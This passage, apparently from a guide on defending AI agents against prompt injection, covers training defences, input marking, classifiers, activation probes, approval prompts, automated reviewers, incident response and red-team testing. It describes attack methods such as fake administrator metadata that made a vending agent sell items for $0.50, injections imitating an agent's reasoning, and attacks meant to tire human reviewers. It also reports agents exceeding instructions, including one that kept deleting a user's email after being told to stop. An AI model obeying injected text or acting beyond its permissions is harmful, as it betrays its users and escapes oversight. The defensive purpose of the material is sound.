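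After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its science and maths scores held steady, but its answers to ordinary questions became slightly worse, beating those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

### Separate channels and preference training

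StruQ, a defence from 2024, tries to give language models something like the separate inputs that protect databases from SQL injection. The harness puts the instruction and the data in different sections of the prompt, each introduced by a reserved marker. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction. Developers then train the model on examples with injections in the data section, using the loss

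L = −log p(y_w | x),

where x is the whole input, including the injection, and y_w is the correct response to the real instruction. Training reduces the loss by making the correct response more likely.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, point out that this loss never shows the model a wrong response. A language model can give an enormous number of responses, so training can make the correct one more likely without making the attacker's preferred one much less likely. This matters little for an image classifier with only a few categories, because making one category more likely makes the others less likely.

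SecAlign therefore trains on triples (x, y_w, y_l), where y_l is the response that obeys the injection. These triples need no human labelling. A developer can insert a second instruction into the data of an ordinary training example and use the responses to the two instructions as y_w and y_l. SecAlign then applies direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one response over another, which has the loss

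L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π_θ gives the probability of a response under the model in training, and π_ref gives it under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences between the two models affect the loss. At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct response and halves that of the wrong one, then with β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Training can reduce the loss both by making the correct response more likely and by making the wrong one less likely.

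In the original tests, SecAlign reduced the success rate of most computer-optimised attacks to under 10%, while one such attack succeeded against StruQ more than half the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presented stronger attacks on both defences that exploit knowledge of the model's architecture. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies preference training, the method used in SecAlign, to the instruction hierarchy. It uses small programs to generate the right and wrong responses to two text-processing instructions.

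Preference training can make a model less useful. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, on the AgentDojo benchmark using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success fell from 36.4% to 6.8%, but the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack also fell, from 63.2% to 45.6%.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model that trains on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to recognise those attacks and little else. Adversarial training keeps generating new attacks for the model to train on. In the largest published example, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model alongside the models it attacked.

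In each round, software picks a task from OpenAI's ordinary training material and a place in it where an outsider could have written something, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defending model to send an API key to a web address. It drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, and revises it based on the response. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. The software then inserts the final version into the task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Training on the results improves both models, so each faces a stronger opponent over time.

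GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once because earlier attackers that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. It learned to write text that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own, as in the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's output, resisted 95.9%.

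The attacks also worked outside the training environments. An agent named Vendy ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent with a message whose fake metadata identified the sender as a trusted administrator. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also got Vendy to cancel another customer's order and to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50.

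Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some sets of tasks from training, including all the agentic coding ones. In these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Ambiguous tasks and grading errors account for part of the lower scores, but resistance still seems to carry over only partly to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks.

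OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training models to resist injection didn't reduce their general abilities or make them refuse more legitimate requests. The main drawback was the computing power needed. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models, which few other developers could afford. OpenAI also has to keep GPT-Red from the public because it is a skilled attacker.

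### From 96.23% to 99.79%

GPT-6 Astra received more training of this kind. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

The test uses automated GPT-Red attacks, which plant instructions in third-party content to make an agent go beyond the user's request. Astra's system card doesn't list the scenarios, but the environments built for GPT-Red are probably a good guide. They include web pages, Gmail messages, calendar entries, the output of developers' own tools, files in coding projects, and images such as screenshots and scanned receipts. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded slightly less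 often on GPT-5.6's cheaper versions, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than on Sol.

This is strong evidence that Astra resists GPT-Red's attacks better than Sol does. It is weaker evidence about other attackers, because both the training and the test used GPT-Red's method. The figure is also an average over single attempts. Gray Swan, an outside company, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

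Scores on older tests rose in the same way until the tests stopped being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 64.9% and Sol scored 100% on a test of known attacks through connected services such as email. OpenAI has since retired that test.

### Attacks that take effect slowly

Many test injections are easy to recognise because they immediately tell the agent to do something unrelated to its task. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks to look like part of the user's work, keeping the attacker's goal but putting several reasonable steps before the harmful one. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against the filter TSGuard.

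Their own defence, CoDeL, trains a model against attacks of this kind. A search program varies the point at which the attack appears, the method and the wording. It favours attacks that succeed often and have a long delay,

Λ = t_dev − t_inj,

where t_inj is the step at which the agent reads the injection and t_dev is the step at which it first departs from its task. After each round of training, the program looks for attacks that still beat the improved model.

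The rewards discourage the model from avoiding attacks by doing nothing. It earns 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also earns 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so a model that refuses the attack but abandons the task scores −0.5, while one that refuses and continues the task scores 3.2. A model that advances the task but also obeys the attacker scores −6.8. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 77.9% to 57.4%.

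With the full CoDeL method, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 4.2% of the time, down from 36.4%, and the model completed more harmless tasks than before. The improvement on harmless tasks may come partly from practice, since the model had trained on AgentDojo tasks. In two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence, 8.1% and 12.4% succeeded. With Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CoDeL, compared with 2.5% against Meta-SecAlign, but the model completed 81.9% of harmless tasks with CoDeL and only 45.6% with Meta-SecAlign. Both test models are small, so the results may not hold for the much larger models in commercial agents.

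### Marking text from outside

A company that can't retrain its model can still change what the model reads. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, makes outside text look different from the rest of the prompt. The harness may put markers around the text, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or encode it, for example in Base64. The prompt also includes an instruction not to follow commands in text that looks like this. The second and third methods change the text throughout, so even a sentence in the middle of a long web page is marked as outside text. This may help with the weakness Ye and colleagues found, in which writing style influenced a model more than the role tags did.

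Marking adds little overhead, although altered text takes more tokens and weaker models may misread an encoded page. It doesn't flag attacks, so it produces no false alarms, but it could make a model ignore instructions the user wanted it to follow.

A similar technique adds a safety reminder to every tool result. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested it on some of AgentDojo's hardest attacks. With Qwen3.5-27B, attack success fell from 34.6% to 0.1%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.0%. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, attack success rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.5%. The technique depends on the model acting on the reminder, so a team should test it with the model it uses.

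### Scanning text and cutting passages out

An injection classifier is a model, usually small, that estimates the probability that incoming text contains an attack. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the text, warn the agent or ask the user. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. Scanning every page and email takes some extra computation, but a small classifier needs much less than the agent's own model.

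False alarms matter because real injections are rare. In the web scan that Check Point Research cited, about one address in 78,000 contained an injection. If an agent read pages at random, a classifier that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 780 false alarms for every real one. An agent that blocked every flagged page would lose useful information, and a person who had to review the alarms would soon stop reading them.

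Yang and colleagues got widely varying results with PIGuard, one such classifier. With Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 36.4% to 17.0% without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. With Llama-3.1-8B, harmless task completion fell from 72.7% to 18.4%, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defence. False alarms are a likely cause of the lost tasks, but the two models may also have reacted differently when the classifier flagged something. A classifier's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect an agent.

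A filter can delete only the suspicious passage instead of rejecting the whole document. PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with the security company, uses a separate language model to find injected text and removes it before the agent reads the rest. The agent could then still summarize an email that had contained a hidden instruction. This requires an extra language model call for each tool result, and the filter may mistakenly delete something the task needs.

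In the same tests, PromptArmor stopped every attack on one benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, but with Llama-3.1-8B the attack success rate rose from 29.9% to 38.9%. On AgentDojo, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 63.2% to 49.3% with Qwen and from 72.7% to 21.3% with Llama. A stronger filtering model might do better but would cost more to run.

MELON looks for an injection's effect on the agent's behaviour by running the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to take the same action, the request can't have caused it, so the retrieved text probably did. With Qwen on AgentDojo, MELON cut attack success to 8.5%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of harmless tasks. The second run also adds considerable computation.

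### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal activations can show that it has read an injection even when it goes on to obey it. Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect this in eight models. A probe is a simple formula,

z = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations at one layer just before the model starts its next response. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that a high z indicates an injection in the latest tool result. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

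The researchers tested the probes on tasks, attacks and system prompts left out of training. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen step with an injection above one without. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test data.

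The probes also did well against attacks that another model had rewritten until they fooled the agent. But that model was set up to fool only the agent, not the probes. An attacker who could see the probes' output, or had a copy of the agent's model, might find text that fools both.

The model's activations can indicate danger even when the model doesn't mention it in its written reasoning, or mentions it and proceeds anyway. Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe as a trigger. When z is high enough, the harness starts the model's next piece of reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections, and repeats this for the following three steps. The table compares this with adding the passage at every step.

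| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, every step | Attack success, probe trigger | Harmless tasks, no defence | Harmless tasks, every step | Harmless tasks, probe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
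| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The probe kept most of the protection and avoided most of the lost work. Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate on harmless tasks still fell by 5.6 percentage points, probably because of false alarms. A false alarm does less harm here than with a blocking filter, since the agent only gets a reminder and can carry on.

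Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which customers of most commercial models don't have. Dong and colleagues found a possible workaround. They fed records of other models' work to Qwen3-8B and applied a probe to Qwen's activations. This probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe, but the method loses much of the savings in computation because the small model has to read everything too. Model developers can build such monitoring into their products. OpenAI already runs classifiers on the activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, though it describes them as a safeguard for sensitive subjects, not against injection.

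### How Anthropic protects its browser agent

A browser agent reads text from strangers on almost every page and can click, type and download. Anthropic combines three methods to protect Claude for Chrome. It plants injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. Classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context window, including images and misleading buttons, and change how Claude behaves when they detect an attack. Human testers keep looking for attacks that training and classifiers miss.

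Anthropic tested these safeguards with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The classifiers and responses from the extension's first release reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%, so attacks succeeded less often against it with the improved safeguards than against Opus 4.5 without them.

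These models are now several releases old, and Anthropic's results don't show how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work by mistake. Anthropic considers even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk.

Anthropic also wrote that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. OpenAI's later results seem to contradict this. In scenarios recreated from a public competition, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. But the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider, so developers have reason to use both human and automated testers.

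### When a low probability is enough

Training and filtering can't guarantee that an injection will fail. A model learns to resist from examples, and nobody can test it on every text an attacker might write. Most filters are models too, so they have the same limitation. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, blocks a forbidden tool call however persuasive the injected text is.

Adding a filter to a model trained to resist injection may help less than their separate failure rates suggest. If the model obeys 1% of attacks and the filter misses 10%, only 0.1% get past both if they fail independently. But a convincing claim of authority, or an email that reads like routine office work, may fool both for the same reason.

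Attackers can also raise their odds of success by trying repeatedly. In OpenAI's test, Astra failed 0.21% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. At Sol's 3.77% rate, the chance would be about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. An attacker can also reach many agents through a popular web page. If a million agents read one malicious page and 0.21% obeyed it, the attacker would control about 2,100 of them.

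A low probability of attacks succeeding is acceptable when a successful attack would do little damage or the user could easily reverse it. If the example assistant can only read email and issues and write summaries for its developer, an occasional misleading summary may be acceptable. If it can change files that the build server publishes automatically, one successful attack could put a backdoor on the computer of everyone who installs the software. The developer should then make the final decision on each release, even if the model resists 99.79% of attacks.

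Training and filtering matter most where fixed rules can't stop an attack. CaMeL's policy, for example, would allow the forged forum announcement, so preventing it depends heavily on whether the model that writes the announcement ignores the planted text.

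## Approvals, monitoring and stopping an agent

If an injection fools the model and no fixed rule forbids the resulting action, the user, or a second model acting in the user's place, can still refuse the action before it happens. If the action goes ahead, the damage depends on how soon somebody stops the agent and how well they can trace what it did.

### Choosing which actions need consent

An agent should need a person's consent for any action that the user couldn't undo, that would be expensive if it went wrong, or that sends data out. Sending an email, for example, should need consent even though it costs nothing, because the user can't take back what it reveals.

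For the example assistant, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Can the developer undo it? | Possible harm | Does data leave? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search project email | Nothing to undo | Little by itself | No | Allow |
| Save a private draft | Yes | Little | No | Allow |
| Change a repository file | Only until others copy or install it | Backdoor, leaked mail | Yes | Ask |
| Post to the forum | Only until others read it | False security warning | Yes | Ask |
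| Post to any other address | No | Leaked mail | Yes | Refuse |

The last rule is a refusal because the developer posts only to the forum. Asking about other addresses would give the developer chances to approve one by mistake.

The harness should enforce approval rules, because a model can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

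### What an approval request should show

An approval request can look harmless because the reason to refuse it lies several steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy every line of the invoices into a file named `report.csv` and request approval to send it to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

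The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
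| The same facts, organised around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. These facts came from a separate program's record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were small and the result is also compatible with no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two prompts.

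An approval prompt that shows only a command can hide what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could reverse the action.

Before publishing a forum post, the example assistant should therefore show the developer the full text, the destination, the sender of the email it drew on, and a warning that readers may see the post before anyone can delete it. The approval should cover only that text and destination. If the assistant changes either, the harness should ask again.

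### When the model decides whether to ask

OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested models with and without this policy in the simulated office work described earlier, where every task could be completed safely.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
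|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol most with transactions, probably because a model can easily detect when it is about to spend money. Astra had less room to improve, since OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions and it already avoided most of these outcomes without the policy.

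Astra's data leaks didn't fall, though the rise from 4.3% to 4.5% is too small to suggest that the policy made them worse. The likely explanation is that a model asks for approval only when it identifies an action as needing it. If an agent attaches the wrong version of a file but treats the message as an ordinary email, telling it to ask before risky actions won't help.

The harness can require approval for every message to an outsider, regardless of how the model assesses it. It could instead track where the data came from, as FIDES does, and request approval only when private data is about to be sent out. The reviewer still has to notice the problem.

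### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

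Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts. Even so, the decline within sessions is good evidence of fatigue.

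Other users turn the permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of file problems. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

Standing rules let the user decide once instead of every time, but in a study by Yan they stopped fewer overreaching actions than case-by-case approval did. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions, while people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 39.6%.

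The rules did little because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.

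Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer, not tests with real people. An attacker could exploit the effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

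*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that organisations with reviewers plant known errors to check whether the reviewers still notice them, move reviewers between tasks, and not let people review work whose approval benefits them. A developer working alone can't do most of this, so the best remedy is to reduce the number of approval requests by forbidding actions the agent never needs and letting it take actions the developer can easily undo without asking first.

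### Letting a second model review commands

Both leading coding agents can now send most approval requests to another model. In Codex, the agent acts freely inside its sandbox, and Auto-review approves or denies actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

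In artificial tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% of actions in which a prompt injection was meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. But it does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. An agent may respond to a denial by trying something similar, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, so Codex stops the run after repeated denials.

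Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files without review, and edit them within the project, where version control can undo a mistake. A classifier checks most other actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Without this context, however, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a value came from, such as the name of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

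The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

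The 17% figure comes from a small sample and an earlier version, but it is a useful warning about rogue actions that no attacker caused. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

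In Trajectory Labs' injection test, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models without auto mode or any permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop and the test provides little evidence of how well it works. The test provides more evidence about Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

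Automated review is a good replacement for prompts that people approve by habit, but not for a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The example developer could personally approve each release and let a model review routine work. With only a few releases a month, fatigue shouldn't be a problem.

### Treating an agent as an insider

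In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues for treating AI models as possible insider risks, even if they aren't malicious. An insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, whether by malice, by mistake or because an attacker controls them. Companies already give staff separate identities, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants similar controls on models, in software that the model can't alter, and wants authorised people to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task.

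He also warns that using one model to monitor another can leave a company with "nested black boxes". This is a fair criticism of relying on Auto-review or auto mode alone, although both products also have fixed rules.

The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters employees, but a company can't count on it to deter an agent. An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone reads a log. Prevention and fast automatic alerts therefore matter more for agents than for employees.

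Nadella asks for tamper-proof, readable evidence of every meaningful action, so that investigators can reconstruct events without relying on the model's own account. The harness should record:

- the text the agent received and where it came from;
- each tool call with its exact arguments, the credential it used and its result;
- each approval, including what the reviewer saw;
- every change to the agent's memory or standing instructions.

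Akto, which sells agent security, points out that a log of only prompts and replies doesn't show what an agent did. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The log also needs protection from outsiders, because it will contain private data. It may contain the attacker's instructions too, so an investigator who asks another agent to summarise it could expose that agent to the same injection.

Automatic monitors can search these records for trouble while the agent is working. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, including customers' use. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are becoming less dependable, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges for Astra. Actions such as connecting to a new address or reading a file of keys should therefore also trigger alerts.

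### Stopping an agent and cleaning up

Suppose the example developer finds a private email in one of the project's public files. The assistant may still be running, and its next action could be worse. A reasonable response has five steps:

1. **Stop the run.** The developer should suspend the program from outside the agent, not type a request to stop. AI Investigations, an independent guide, advises suspending the program instead of killing it, because killing it destroys evidence in the computer's memory.
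2. **Revoke the credentials.** The developer should cancel the assistant's keys and login sessions at the services that issued them. This works even if the program won't stop or an attacker has copied a key. If a key may have leaked, this step should come first.
3. **Preserve the record.** The developer should copy the context window, stored memory and logs before resetting anything, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The guide also advises against asking the agent for an explanation at this stage, because the answer would contaminate the record.
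4. **Remove what the attacker left.** The planted instruction may be in the assistant's memory or in a standing file such as `AGENTS.md`, and reinstalling the software won't remove it from either. The developer should also delete or block the original email so that the assistant can't retrieve it again.
5. **Find what else the agent touched.** The developer should check the repository, the forum and the mail service, using their own records as well as the assistant's. Other agents may have read its output, and other people may have installed a changed file.

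An organisation can base more detailed procedures on the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The framework has separate sample playbooks for prompt injection and for attacks on an agent's memory. The organisation should also rehearse its procedures, because a team that has never revoked an agent's credentials may not know where they all are.

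Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) says that stopping an agent takes minutes, but finding out what it did takes much longer. It adds that there is often no attacker. If the developer finds no planted text, the assistant may have copied the email while trying to document a bug. The developer should then correct the instructions or access that allowed the mistake before giving the assistant new credentials. Either way, the developer should tell the people whose email became public, since they may need to change a password or warn others.

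## Testing an agent and reading published attack rates

The example developer, like anyone responsible for an agent, can test its defences before a leak happens by attacking it. Security specialists call this red teaming. Companies that develop models do it before a release and publish the share of attacks that succeeded. These figures need careful reading, because testers have reported attack success rates of 2% and 96% against the same defence.

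### Running a test

A test needs harmful goals, which the developer can draw from an inventory of what the agent reads, holds and can do. For the example assistant, the goals would include leaking private mail through the public repository, adding malicious code and posting false news in the developer's name. Ordinary software should be able to check whether an attack reached its goal. For example, the developer could put a made-up password-reset link in a test mailbox and count an attack as successful if the link later appears in the repository or a web post. The test should use dummy accounts on an isolated network, and the developer should confirm the isolation before starting.

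Testers should place attacks in realistic tasks, such as a request to summarise the week's bug reports. In tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan planted text only in places that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach and that had room for a long message. The harmful action should also resemble the agent's normal work. For an agent that sorts email, it could be marking a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. The agent is more likely to carry out this request than one unrelated to email.

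The developer should also request each harmful action openly, as the user. If the agent can't perform the action even then, a failed attack shows only that the agent lacks the ability, and a more capable model might carry out the attacker's request. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the AgentDojo benchmark includes this check.

The developer should then tell the attackers which defences the agent has, and let them see how it responds and revise their text over many attempts. Some scenarios should be kept back until the end, since a defence tuned on one set of attacks may work only on that set.

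An attack success rate can count either attempts or scenarios. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeed 20 times, always in the same scenario. They have succeeded in 1% of attempts and 10% of scenarios. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how often a stray injection will work, and the rate per scenario for estimating how many of the agent's tasks a persistent attacker could subvert.

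Neither number means much without the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent can block every attack by refusing every request. The developer should measure that share both with and without attacks present. The developer can also use the same test environment to find rogue actions that no attacker caused, by adding some ambiguous or impossible tasks and checking what the agent does.

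### AgentDojo

Researchers often test defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around four simulated workplaces. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace.

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
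| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. After each run, a program checks the simulated bank to see which payments went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

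The benchmark produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. The other two scores are measured on pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met. In 2024, more capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they attempted to. A weak model's low attack success rate therefore may not mean that it resists attacks.

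AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs. Its designers intended other researchers to add new attacks as defences improved, but many papers have reported results only for its original attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Claude models now do so well on most public injection tests that the tests no longer distinguish one model from another.

### How twelve defences fared against adaptive attackers

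*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against relying on fixed attacks. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

All the attackers worked in a loop. They proposed some text, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and used them to write the next ones. The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

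- A gradient method used the target model's internal calculations to choose replacement words.
- A reinforcement learning method trained an attacking model on its own successes and failures.
- A search method had a language model rewrite the best attempts so far.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Attacker | Attack success |
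|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Search | Over 95% |
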